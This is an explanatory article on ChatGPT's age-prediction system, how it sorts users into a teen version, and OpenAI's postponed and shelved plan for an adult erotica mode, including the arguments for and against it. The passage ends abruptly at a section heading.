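# ChatGPT's age prediction and OpenAI's plan for an adult content mode

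## What OpenAI planned and what happened

ChatGPT is a chatbot from the American company OpenAI, and at the start of 2026 it had about 800 million weekly users. OpenAI's minimum age is 13, so both teenagers and adults use it. From September 2025 the company worked on two changes to how ChatGPT treats the two groups. One was age prediction, a model that uses a person's account and usage habits to estimate whether they are under 18. The other was adult mode, a planned setting that would have let adults have sexual text conversations with the chatbot.

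OpenAI launched age prediction in January 2026 but has not launched adult mode. Since August, the company has used age prediction to place suspected minors in ChatGPT for Teens, a restricted version. OpenAI delayed adult mode from December 2025 to early 2026, then postponed it again without setting a new date, and shelved it in late March 2026. An OpenAI executive had told reporters that the company wanted to improve age prediction before introducing the mode. Much of the debate over sexual chat therefore became about how well software can tell a 17-year-old from an adult.

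### What adult mode would have contained

OpenAI never released adult mode, so descriptions of it come from executives' remarks and press reports. Sam Altman, the chief executive, promised "erotica for verified adults". Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, briefed reporters on the plan in December 2025. After that briefing, Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025) described the mode as covering sexually explicit erotica and roleplay.

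The limits became clearer in March 2026. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which drew on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, users would have been able to have lewd conversations with ChatGPT but not to generate explicit images, audio or video. An OpenAI spokesperson described this as smut rather than pornography. The same distinction appeared in Weatherbed's story for The Verge, *OpenAI’s adult mode will reportedly be smutty, not pornographic*. As reported, the spokesperson's description set no limit on how explicit the text could be.

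ChatGPT already discusses sex education, relationships and health, but may refuse sexually explicit requests, according to a Brazilian newspaper column, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). Adult mode would have loosened this restriction for adults and kept other prohibitions in place. Altman said that OpenAI would still not allow content that harms others, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported for Fortune in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*.

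### The announcements of autumn 2025

OpenAI announced age prediction on September 16, 2025, four weeks before Altman promised erotica, and presented it as protection for teenagers. OpenAI explained in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that it would send users under 18 to a version of ChatGPT that blocks graphic sexual content, among other restrictions. If the system was not confident about someone's age, it would treat them as under 18. Adults would then have ways to "prove their age to unlock adult capabilities", but OpenAI did not list those capabilities.

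In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, an essay published the same day, Altman (2025) wrote that ChatGPT would not flirt much by default, but that an adult who asked for flirtatious talk "should get it". He also quoted OpenAI's internal slogan, "Treat our adult users like adults". The plan to allow erotica extended the approach he had already described.

He took that step on October 14 in a post on X, which MediaPost's *OpenAI Moves Into Erotica, Behind Age-Gated ChatGPT* quoted. Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about users' mental health, but now had new tools and could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". He said erotica would follow in December, once the company had put in place a fuller age gate, meaning the full system for deciding who gets the adult experience and who gets the restricted one.

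The reaction seems to have surprised Altman. On October 15 he posted that erotica was "just one example" of the greater freedom he had in mind for adults, as quoted in The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Scrambles to Clear Up His ChatGPT Porn Post* (2025). He also compared the plan to the way society treats R-rated films. The investor Mark Cuban had already raised a practical objection that would persist until the plan ended. He did not see how OpenAI could "age gate successfully enough", Quiroz-Gutierrez reported.

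### Where OpenAI tied the mode to age prediction

OpenAI postponed the launch of adult mode in December. On December 11, the day the company released GPT-5.2, Simo told reporters that she expected adult mode in the first quarter of 2026. Peters (2025) reported in the Verge article *ChatGPT’s ‘adult mode’ is expected to debut in Q1 2026* that she said the company wanted to get better at age prediction before introducing the feature. OpenAI was then in the early stages of testing its age prediction model in certain countries, to see how well it could identify teenagers "and not mis-identify adults".

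Simo's remark covers two kinds of mistake. The model can classify a user under 18 as an adult, and with adult mode switched on, such a missed minor could have reached sexual content. It can also classify an adult as under 18, and such a misjudged adult loses access to whatever is restricted to adults until they verify their age.

This briefing is the clearest statement of the link between the two projects, but the evidence is rather thin. Simo's condition is known only from a reporter's paraphrase of a spoken remark. The Verge reported no error rate that the model had to reach and no test it had to pass. Platformer's report on the same briefing gave the new date and the contents of the mode but left out the condition. The omission is no reason to doubt the condition, since two reporters can report different details of the same event. But without a published target, outsiders could not tell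 later whether OpenAI had met its condition.

OpenAI began the general rollout of age prediction on January 20, 2026, and planned to extend it to the European Union some weeks later. Adults whom the model had wrongly restricted could regain full access by sending a selfie through Persona, an outside identity-verification company. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), OpenAI's announcement, is mostly about teenagers. In one sentence about adults, OpenAI wrote that the system "also enables us to treat adults like adults". The announcement does not mention adult mode or erotica.

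Altman had used almost the same phrase in October, when he promised erotica. The similarity proves little by itself, because he had already applied the slogan more broadly in his September essay, to flirtation and to helping an adult write a story that depicts a suicide.

On the day of the rollout, Reuters explicitly linked age prediction to the adult content mode. In *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT*, Babu (2026) wrote that the launch came as OpenAI "prepares to allow adult content on the popular chatbot", and repeated Simo's date and Altman's promise. The story contains no new statement from OpenAI about the mode, so the explicit link comes from Simo's remarks in December, which Reuters connected to the January launch. Altman's October post had tied erotica to age-gating in general, not to this particular model.

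### Postponement and shelving

OpenAI kept working on the mode through the winter. In February 2026, the technology site Android Authority found evidence that OpenAI was preparing a feature labelled "Naughty chats". A month later, the site's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026) reported a delay.

In early March, a spokesperson said that OpenAI was postponing the launch to work on things that mattered to more users: gains in intelligence, improvements to ChatGPT's personality, personalization, and a more proactive chatbot. The spokesperson added that OpenAI still believed in treating adults like adults, but "getting the experience right will take more time". The statement, as printed in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*, does not mention age prediction. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again* described the launch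 as pushed to an unspecified time.

Android Authority accepted the spokesperson's statement and wrote that the team did not appear to be running into roadblocks. Weatherbed, writing for The Verge, instead attributed the delay to reported internal concerns about moderation and safeguarding children. Simo's December condition makes Weatherbed's account easier to believe, or at least makes it odd that the official statement did not mention these issues.

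In late March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the mode indefinitely. Staff, advisers and investors had objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI told the newspaper that before deciding on the product, it wanted to do long-term research on how sexual chats and emotional attachment to a chatbot affect people.

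Some of the coverage went further. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) described OpenAI as "nixing" the plan, and Slashdot ran its item under the headline *OpenAI Abandons ChatGPT's Erotic Mode* (2026). The Slashdot item quotes TechCrunch, which asked OpenAI for comment and was told the company had "nothing further to add". OpenAI had announced that it was deferring the decision, with no timetable, so "shelved" is accurate, but nothing in the company's reported statements supports "cancelled".

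On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a renamed and expanded version of its under-18 experience. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that users are placed in it automatically if they state an age between 13 and 17 or if the age prediction system estimates that they are under 18. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) also reported that placement is automatic in both cases. Adult mode is not part of OpenAI's announcement.

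OpenAI appears to have made no new public statement about the adult content mode between March and early December 2026. On September 6, A Crítica described the mode as postponed without a date but not cancelled, which matches OpenAI's position in March.

### Stating, estimating and proving an age

Altman promised erotica to "verified" adults, but Simo made the adult mode's launch depend on a model that estimates users' ages. Regulators call the first method age verification and the second age estimation.

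The general term is age assurance, which covers any method of establishing how old a user is. In comments on draft European guidelines for protecting minors online, the European Data Protection Board, or EDPB (2025), divided it into self-declaration, age estimation and age verification. European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the protection of minors under the DSA* lists the same three for the guidelines that the Commission went on to publish. The law firm VBB (2025) summarized the draft definitions:

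- Self-declaration relies on the user to give an age or an age range.
- Age estimation lets a provider establish that a user is *likely* to be of a certain age, or above or below one.
- Age verification relies on physical identifiers or verified sources of identification, and gives a high degree of certainty.

Typing in a date of birth is self-declaration, and checking an official identity document is verification. CADE's *EU guidelines on keeping children safe online under the Digital Services Act* classes the analysis of faces and behavior patterns as estimation, which includes ChatGPT's age prediction because it relies on patterns of use. The terms vary slightly, and the international standard ISO/IEC 27566-1 uses verification, estimation and "inference", according to a summary by the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation.

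If a 15-year-old signs up for ChatGPT with a false date of birth, self-declaration fails. Because lying is so easy, the EDPB has expressed serious doubts about relying on self-declaration where the risks are high. Age prediction may still catch the teenager, since the stated age is only one of the signals the model uses, but it may also miss them. A requirement to prove age would be harder to get around because the teenager would need an adult's document or face, but every adult who wanted access would have to provide proof too. The EDPB considers age estimation less precise than verification. It adds that estimation can still intrude more on privacy, because a provider may have to profile users on a large scale to do it.

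ChatGPT uses all three methods. It treats users who say they are 13 to 17 as minors, estimates the age of other users with a model, and lets adults wrongly classified as minors prove their age through Persona. In OpenAI's account of the January rollout, proof of age is only used to lift restrictions. The account mentions no check for users the model already classifies as adults, although Altman had written in September that OpenAI might ask for an ID in some cases or countries.

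The selfie is verification in the sense that OpenAI offers it as a way for users to confirm their age. But the European scheme counts facial analysis as estimation, so if software only judges how old the user looks, the selfie would be a second estimate, made from different evidence. An identity document is stricter proof of age.

It is uncertain how adult mode would have combined these methods. Altman's word "verified" suggests that adults would have had to prove their age, and Reuters interpreted it that way. The Next Web, looking back in March, described an approach that relied on AI-based age prediction rather than hard identity checks. If every adult had needed to show a document before the first explicit message, a minor whom the model mistook for an adult would still have faced that check, so the model's mistakes would have mattered much less. Simo made the mode's release depend on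 better predictions, which suggests that OpenAI meant to rely heavily on them.

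## How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

Age prediction runs on ChatGPT's consumer plans. The model combines facts about an account and how its owner uses it, which OpenAI calls signals. OpenAI has described the signals and how users can appeal through Persona in some detail, but has published very little about how the model turns the signals into a decision.

### The signals

When the rollout began in January 2026, OpenAI named four signals:

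- how long the account has existed
- the times of day when the user is typically active
- patterns of use over time
- the age the user has stated

OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, which the company revises from time to time, lists the general topics a user talks about as a fifth signal. The page already included this signal in February, when Kicevski (2026) quoted it in *OpenAI will estimate ChatGPT users’ ages from their activity*. In August, *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide* by Ortutay (2026) of the Associated Press also listed "types of queries" as a factor. OpenAI presents its lists as examples, so the model may use other signals too.

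Topics are arguably the most revealing of the five, but the January announcement did not mention them, unless OpenAI counted them among patterns of use. The company has not explained how the model gets them. Software could label each conversation, for example as "algebra homework", and pass only the label to the model, or the model could read the text itself. The word "general" suggests labels, though this is a guess.

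None of these signals is strong by itself. Someone who stops using ChatGPT on weekday mornings and returns in the late afternoon might be at school, or at a job that doesn't involve it. Students ask about algebra homework, but so do their parents and teachers. The age of an account is also limited evidence. ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022, and a child who signed up that month on turning 13, the minimum age, was only 17 four years later.

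A stated age under 18 is good evidence because adults have little reason to claim to be younger, but a stated age over 18 is poor evidence because teenagers may lie to pass as adults. The model therefore has to combine several weak signals, which may be nearly the same for a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old who are both students.

The trade site Biometric Update called the method age inference, which is also one of the terms in the ISO standard. The term fits because the model estimates age from the account alone. If a parent and child share an account, their signals mix. Someone who uses ChatGPT without logging in has no account history. Torney and Radesky of the children's media group Common Sense Media pointed out in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that outsiders do not know how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or who gave a false age.

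### From score to threshold

OpenAI has not described the calculation, but its wording implies degrees of likelihood. The model estimates whether an account "likely belongs" to a minor, and the company has a rule for cases where it is "not confident". ChatGPT's system probably works in two steps, as similar systems usually do. The model would turn the signals into a score that rises with the likelihood that the user is under 18. The system would then treat every account that scores above a threshold set by the company as a minor's.

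Suppose three hypothetical accounts have scores of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.5, only the account at 0.9 is classified as a minor's. If OpenAI lowers the threshold to 0.3, the account at 0.4 is too. The model and its scores are unchanged, so the lower threshold catches more minors but also misclassifies more adults as minors.

OpenAI treats doubtful cases as minors, which amounts to preferring a low threshold for classifying a user as under 18. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that this rule also covered cases of "incomplete information" and that the under-18 experience was the default. Altman made the same promise in his essay that day, in a passage quoted in the blog post *OpenAI policy for teens* (2025): "If there is doubt, we’ll play it safe". By January, OpenAI was saying a little more vaguely that it would "default to a safer experience".

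The rule implies that the score threshold should be below a 50% chance that the user is a minor. A model like this is almost never certain, so OpenAI must have decided how much doubt to accept, but it has not published the threshold.

The phrase "incomplete information" is just as vague. A week-old account has almost no history, so on a strict reading every new user who claims to be an adult would start in the under-18 experience. OpenAI has not said that it does this. It says on its help page that an account can move to the under-18 experience after its owner has used the adult one, so at least some people get the adult experience before the system flags them.

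Besides the threshold, OpenAI's announcements and help pages do not give the weight of each signal, the type of model, how often the model reassesses an account, or how often it is wrong. OpenAI also does not explain where it gets the true ages it would need to train and check the model. Stated ages are unreliable for the users the model most needs to identify, and Persona's results come largely from people who think the model has misjudged them. In January, OpenAI wrote that deploying the system was helping it learn which signals improve accuracy, but it did not say how it measures accuracy.

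### Which version the user gets

ChatGPT places users in the under-18 experience if they give an age under 18 or the model estimates that they are under 18. They cannot leave it by entering an adult date of birth. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026), the protections apply to suspected minors regardless of the birthdate in their profile. Account settings show users whether ChatGPT treats them as over or under 18, but users cannot edit their date of birth there.

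As of mid-November 2026, OpenAI warned on its help page that age predictions can change over time, and that a new one can move an adult's account into ChatGPT for Teens. The account stays active, and the user receives an email and a prompt to verify their age. A change in the user's habits or in OpenAI's model may be the cause, but OpenAI does not explain on the page what can trigger a new prediction.

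OpenAI turns off the teen version for an account when ChatGPT determines that the user is 18 or older, or when a verified date of birth shows that they have turned 18. OpenAI says it turns on the teen version only for "eligible" accounts, but the help page does not define the term.

### What the under-18 experience restricts

At the January launch, OpenAI gave five examples of content to which the under-18 experience should reduce exposure:

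- graphic violence or gore
- viral challenges that could encourage minors to do something risky or harmful
- sexual, romantic or violent roleplay
- depictions of self-harm
- material that promotes extreme ideals of beauty, unhealthy dieting or body shaming

The item on roleplay overlaps most with the planned adult mode. OpenAI's promise to "reduce exposure" is weaker than the "blocking graphic sexual content" for minors that it announced in September 2025.

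The November help page lists four of the five examples and leaves out self-harm. OpenAI probably hasn't loosened this restriction, since in August it named self-harm as one of the areas where the teen version has protections. That doesn't show how well the restrictions work, and Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated the product "Unacceptable Risk" in October 2026.

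Being classed as a minor affects more than content. OpenAI does not show ads to users it predicts are under 18, and it reserves some new features for adults. Its *ChatGPT release notes* from autumn 2026 limit two features to users aged 18 and older: dots, which are agents that keep working between conversations, and a tool that suggests the user's next message in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. OpenAI does not explain in these entries how it checks age. If it relies on the same classification, adults misclassified as minors lose these features too.

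### The appeal through Persona

An adult in the teen version can keep using it, because age prediction does not force anyone to verify their age. To get the adult version back, they open the account settings, select "Verify age" and follow Persona's steps. OpenAI's January announcement mentioned only a selfie. By November, OpenAI said that the check varies by country and that Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both.

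For the selfie, the user takes a photo in real time with a phone or webcam. For the ID check, they upload a picture of a passport, driver's license or similar document that shows their full name, date of birth and face. They may cover ID numbers. Persona checks the date of birth and compares the photo on the document with the selfie. OpenAI says people who cannot take a selfie can use an ID instead.

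OpenAI receives "your date of birth or an age prediction" but not the selfie or the document, which Persona deletes within seven days after verification. The word "prediction" suggests that when Persona has only a selfie, it estimates the user's age from their face. The selfie check would then be a second estimate rather than proof of age.

After a user passes the age check, ChatGPT removes the teen protections and OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account, so no later estimate can restore the protections. This would also apply to a 16-year-old who looked old enough to pass the selfie check.

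The appeal is less widely available than OpenAI first suggested. In January, OpenAI promised that wrongly restricted users would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. The November help page opens with a notice that verification "varies by account". Adults can verify at any time if a new prediction has moved them out of the adult version, but otherwise they have to check whether their account has the option. An adult whom ChatGPT has treated as a minor from the start may therefore have no way to appeal, and OpenAI does not explain what makes an account ineligible. A bug in the mobile apps was also showing "Verify age" to people who could not use it.

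An appeal can also fail. Another OpenAI help page, *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*, mentions a limit on unsuccessful attempts. Users who reach it have to contact support, and the teen protections may stay in place.

OpenAI also suggests that people who do not want it to predict their age verify it instead, if they have the option. But the settings do not show this option for accounts that ChatGPT already identifies as 18 or older. Adults whom the model classifies correctly therefore seem unable to opt out through the settings, although they can email OpenAI to object to how it uses their data.

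### The EU and Italy

OpenAI delayed age prediction in the European Union "to account for regional requirements", a phrase repeated in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026). The January announcement did not give an exact date or name the requirements. The system appears to have been running in at least one EU country by November, because OpenAI writes that users in Italy who verify their age are exempt from further age prediction.

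Users in Italy also have to complete a separate age check to keep using ChatGPT, because of legal requirements that OpenAI does not spell out. In February, Kicevski reported that they had 60 days to do it. OpenAI deactivates the accounts of people who miss the deadline, but they can regain access by verifying their age through Stripe, a payments company. This does not change the age status that ChatGPT uses to choose a version, so an adult who was in the teen version before the deactivation has to verify again, with Persona, to leave it.

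### Four users

The table shows the results for four hypothetical users who are outside Italy and haven't verified their age. The 16-year-old who claims to be 25 has two rows because the result depends on whether the model identifies them as under 18.

| User | Stated age | Model's estimate | Version of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-year-old | 16 | Makes no difference | Under-18 experience |
| 16-year-old | 25 | Under 18 | Under-18 experience |
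| 16-year-old | 25 | 18 or over | Adult version |
| 30-year-old | 30 | 18 or over | Adult version |
| 30-year-old | 30 | Under 18 | Under-18 experience, unless they verify their age |

ChatGPT applies the restrictions to any user who states an age under 18, so a wrong estimate by the model has no effect on a 16-year-old who states their real age.

If a 16-year-old claims to be 25, ChatGPT places them in the under-18 experience only if other signals outweigh the false age. The teenager may then be able to verify their age with Persona, where an ID would show their real age and a selfie might. If the signals are too weak, the teenager gets the adult version, and OpenAI's description of age prediction doesn't mention asking for proof at this point. The model may still classify them as a minor later, since the estimate can change as the account builds up a history.

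A 30-year-old whom the model correctly classifies as an adult will probably notice nothing. To OpenAI, this account could look much like that of a minor the model mistook for an adult, because both users state an adult age, score below the threshold, and don't have to prove their age.

How a 30-year-old misjudged as under 18 learns of the mistake and corrects it depends on when it happens. If they were using the adult version and a new estimate moved them, they get an email and can go straight to Persona to verify their age. Once they pass, they get the adult version back and the model no longer assesses their account. If ChatGPT put them in the under-18 experience from the beginning, they may never get an email, and they have to check the settings to find out whether they can verify.

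## OpenAI's case for allowing adult content

OpenAI made its case for adult mode in an essay by Altman, his posts on X, and successive versions of the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. Most of the reasoning is in the September 2025 essay.

### Why OpenAI wanted to sort users by age

Altman says three principles conflict: privacy, freedom and the protection of teenagers. People confide in ChatGPT much as they do in a doctor or a lawyer, so he wants their conversations to have similar protection. He thinks adults should have freedom "as far as possible without causing harm or undermining anyone else's freedom". For teenagers, he puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom.

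Altman gives two examples, flirtation and fiction about suicide. He says ChatGPT should flirt with adults who ask for it. He calls the second example much more difficult. ChatGPT should not give instructions for suicide by default, but it should help an adult write a story in which a character dies by suicide. It would refuse to flirt with a teenager or help one write such a story.

Suppose a 40-year-old novelist and a 15-year-old ask ChatGPT for the same scene, and it cannot tell them apart. Writing the scene would give the teenager something that OpenAI considers unsafe at that age, but refusing would deny the novelist help that OpenAI thinks an adult should have. A company that puts teenagers' safety first will refuse both, which leaves adults under limits meant for children.

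Applied to erotica, which Altman does not mention in the essay, the argument goes like this:

1. Adults should be free to use ChatGPT as they like, unless this causes harm or limits someone else's freedom.
2. Teenagers need stricter limits, including a ban on sexual content.
3. If ChatGPT cannot tell teenagers from adults, everyone has to live under the stricter limits.
4. If it can tell them apart, protecting teenagers is no longer a reason to restrict adults.
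5. OpenAI should therefore sort users by age and let adults have erotica.

This argument is attractive because adults and teenagers both gain. Once OpenAI knows who is a teenager, it can tighten the rules for teenagers and relax them for adults. Altman acknowledges that asking for an ID in some cases would be a privacy compromise for adults, but he considers it worthwhile.

### What the Model Spec allows

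OpenAI had already appealed to users' freedom and set a condition about age 16 months before Altman's essay. When it introduced the Model Spec in May 2024, its rules barred models from responding with "NSFW" (not safe for work) content, which covered erotica, extreme gore and profanity. But OpenAI added that it was exploring whether it could "responsibly provide the ability to generate NSFW content in age-appropriate contexts". The magazine Reason quoted OpenAI's explanation that people should have the flexibility to use its services as they see fit, within its usage policies.

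Joanne Jang, an OpenAI model lead who helped write the document, explained the thinking behind it in Michigan Public's NPR story *ChatGPT maker OpenAI exploring how to 'responsibly' make AI erotica*. She said the company wanted people to have as much control as the law and other people's rights allowed, and she ruled out deepfakes. She said whether the result might count as pornography depended on the definition. A spokesperson told Quartz that OpenAI had "no intention to create AI-generated pornography". The company drew a similar line between smut and pornography in 2026.

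OpenAI loosened its rules in February 2025. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), it embraced "intellectual freedom" and wrote that no idea was inherently off limits to discuss, as long as the model did not cause significant harm "to the user or others". The post does not mention sex, but Fortune (2025) reported that the new rules permitted written erotica in appropriate contexts and that OpenAI called the change a move away from "AI paternalism". The Decoder reported that OpenAI was also planning a "grown-up mode".

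That phrase was still in the Model Spec of October 27, 2025, two weeks after Altman promised erotica. OpenAI (2025) wrote there that many users and developers had supported such a mode, and that it was exploring how to let them generate erotica and gore in age-appropriate contexts. This was broader than the adult mode OpenAI later described to reporters, because it included gore and extended to the API, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models.

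The October 2025 version bans models from producing sexual content involving minors, even in fiction, and nobody can override this rule. It classes erotica as only "sensitive", which means models should not write it except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or other suitable contexts. Users and developers cannot override this restriction, so a user could not have unlocked erotica just by claiming to be 30. OpenAI can override it, and the document gives a user's age as an example of a reason to vary rules of this type. The company could therefore have allowed erotica for adults without changing its most basic rules.

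Both the 2024 and 2025 versions include an example in which a user asks for a "steamy story" about two people having sex on a train. OpenAI recommended a refusal in 2024 and, in October 2025, a story with plenty of sexual tension but nothing explicit. The exception for artistic contexts is apparently narrower than it sounds, since a short story is artistic by most definitions. OpenAI relaxed its rule on profanity much further, and ChatGPT may swear if a user simply asks it to talk like a realistic pirate.

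In December 2025 OpenAI added separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes safeguards under which the model should take extra care with romantic or sexualized roleplay and with explicit content. This is the two-rule arrangement from Altman's essay, but OpenAI has put only the stricter rule, for teenagers, into effect.

OpenAI published the current Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and said in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganized the guidance around five values. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His comparison covers the whole document, so it is weak evidence about any single rule. But there is no sign that OpenAI has opened ChatGPT to erotica, and A Crítica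 described the old restrictions as still in place in September.

### Altman's defense of the plan

When Altman promised erotica on October 14, 2025, he began with mental health rather than teenagers. In the post, which 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary* quotes, he wrote that OpenAI's caution had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people who had no mental health problems.

Like the argument about age, this one holds that OpenAI restricts everyone to protect vulnerable people, and that better tools let it lift the restriction for the rest. But the vulnerable people here include adults, and an age model cannot identify adults in crisis. Altman seems to have recognized this. Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash* reports him saying that the new freedoms would not "apply across the board" and that OpenAI would treat users in mental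 health crises very differently. The plan therefore relied on identifying users in crisis as well as minors.

The next day, after criticism from Mark Cuban, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and others, Altman defended the plan on principle. In a post that Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted, he wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and that giving people a lot of freedom in how they use AI was an important part of its mission. The most persuasive version of this argument is that nobody elected OpenAI, so it should need a better reason than distaste to refuse adults something they may lawfully read.

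*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which OpenAI published in the month it shelved adult mode, makes a related argument. It says OpenAI imposes rules that could limit intellectual freedom only when it believes they are necessary. It also says OpenAI does not want to be "adjudicating morality", although that remark was about whether models should obey instructions, not about erotica. But OpenAI acknowledges in the post that deciding what is "helpful and safe" involves value judgments. Allowing erotica at 18 is a value judgment, and so is banning it, so OpenAI can try to make few such judgments but cannot avoid them altogether.

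Altman's comparison with R-rated films is a good argument for an age limit. Society already lets adults see things that it keeps from children, and few people think this insults either group. But a film is finished before it is rated, and every viewer sees the same one. A chatbot writes erotica during the conversation, in response to what the user wants, and the exchange can go on for months. The comparison therefore doesn't help much in judging whether this product is suitable for adults.

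Renee DiResta, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, made a more practical argument in the 2024 NPR story. She saw serious risks, but thought it better for OpenAI to offer legal pornography "with safety in mind" than for people to get it from open-source models built without such care. There was also demand. About 29 million people were actively using chatbots designed for romantic or sexual bonding in October 2025, according to research by Zilan Qian of Oxford University's China Policy Lab, cited in the Associated Press story *Dating chatbot expert* (O'Brien, 2025).

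DiResta's argument works best if adult mode would mostly have drawn people away from less careful services. But given ChatGPT's size, it seems quite possible that the mode would mostly have introduced new people to sexual chat. If only 4% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had tried the mode, they would have outnumbered the 29 million.

### The commercial motive

OpenAI also had business reasons for the mode. Elon Musk's company xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, had introduced an animated character that flirts with paying subscribers, while OpenAI mostly pitched its subscriptions for professional use. O'Brien noted that OpenAI was losing more money than it made and had a $500 billion valuation to justify. Qian told him that erotic content would bring the company "quick money".

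Qian is an outsider, and in the October posts that Fortune and the Associated Press quoted, Altman talked about freedom rather than revenue. But he had linked sex and growth himself on a podcast in August 2025. He said he was proud that OpenAI had resisted things that would "juice growth or revenue" but conflict with its long-term goal, and gave the example that it hadn't put a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT. He added that the company did sometimes get tempted.

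Critics could reasonably call the October promise a reversal. In Altman's defense, a sexual avatar is a character that a company designs to attract users, whereas adult mode would have answered requests from adults who wanted erotica. That distinction is not entirely clear, because Altman also said a coming version of ChatGPT would act like a friend and seem very "human-like" if the user wanted.

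In its March 2026 post, OpenAI said it intends to optimize the model's responses for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. That promise would rule out training an erotic product to keep people talking, though OpenAI could still launch one to make money.

Erotica might not have helped OpenAI's business. Civitai, a platform for AI-generated art, allowed mature content early on, partly to grow. It later blocked deepfakes of real people under pressure from credit card processors and a new US law on nonconsensual images. O'Brien reported that engagement then fell. Cuban predicted that adult mode would hurt OpenAI's business because parents would keep their children off ChatGPT. Some of OpenAI's investors later objected to the plan.

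A commercial motive is a reason to look harder at the assumptions that OpenAI would have profited from believing, but it does not make Altman's argument wrong.

### Does sorting by age justify erotica?

It is hard to dispute that OpenAI needs some way to tell teenagers and adults apart if it wants different rules for them. But while an adult mode requires sorting users by age, doing so doesn't show that the mode is safe for adults.

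OpenAI has sorted users by age since January 2026 without offering erotica to adults, which shows that the two decisions are separate.

The claim that sorting users by age removes the need to restrict adults also assumes that the sorting works. As long as the model misses some minors, protecting teenagers remains a reason for caution. The strength of that reason depends on how many minors the model misses and what they can then access. More mistakes might be acceptable under a rule that lets adults flirt with ChatGPT than under one that lets them have explicit roleplay.

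Even if OpenAI could sort adults from minors perfectly, Altman would still have to assume that sexual chat with ChatGPT does not seriously harm the adults who choose it, because his principle gives adults freedom only where it does not cause harm. He could have avoided this assumption by arguing that adults are entitled to take risks with their own well-being, as they do when they drink alcohol. But OpenAI counted harm to the user as a limit in February 2025, and Altman made an exception for people in crisis.

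The premise may be true for most adults, but neither the September essay nor the quoted October posts contain evidence for it. OpenAI was evidently no longer willing to assume the premise was true when it shelved the mode pending long-term research.

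## The case against sexual chat even for adults

OpenAI's advisers doubted that sexual chat was safe even for adults. They thought it could make people emotionally dependent on a chatbot, and an age gate doesn't protect adults from that risk.

### The Expert Council's warning

On October 14, 2025, hours before Altman promised on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica, OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. The eight outside members included specialists in psychology, public health and mental health technology design. Their role was to advise OpenAI, which wrote in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make".

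OpenAI briefed the council on adult mode in January 2026, and every member opposed it. This account comes from a Wall Street Journal report, summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The members argued that AI-generated erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would find ways to access it. One of them pointed to users who had formed intense bonds with ChatGPT and then died by suicide, and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council that it planned to go ahead despite their concerns.

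The council's unanimous opposition matters because OpenAI chose the members itself. But the suicides the member cited happened without any adult mode. They are a reason to worry about attachment to chatbots in general, but they aren't evidence of how much sexual content would add to the danger, so the council was making an informed guess about that.

According to Tangermann's *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"*, OpenAI answered that it would encourage users of the mode to seek relationships in the real world. It's hard to see how that would have worked. A chatbot playing a lover would have to break character to recommend other people, and users who wanted the roleplay might well find this annoying and ignore it.

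### What OpenAI's staff feared

Altman had not told his employees in advance that he would announce erotica. Some of them later raised risks of their own, as The Decoder reports:

- Users might use the mode compulsively.
- They might drift toward more and more extreme content.
- Sexual chats might take the place of friendships and romantic relationships.

All three fears have a plausible mechanism. A chatbot is available at any hour and rarely turns anyone down. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a paper on the psychology of relationships, argues that chatbots tend to affirm what users bring to them, however taboo, whereas people who are close to us sometimes surprise us and change us. Someone used to a partner with no wishes of its own may also find it harder to negotiate with a human partner.

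Staff also struggled to get ChatGPT to write erotica while reliably blocking scenes of non-consensual acts or child sexual abuse. Even a perfect age gate would not have helped, because adults can ask for such scenes too.

### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

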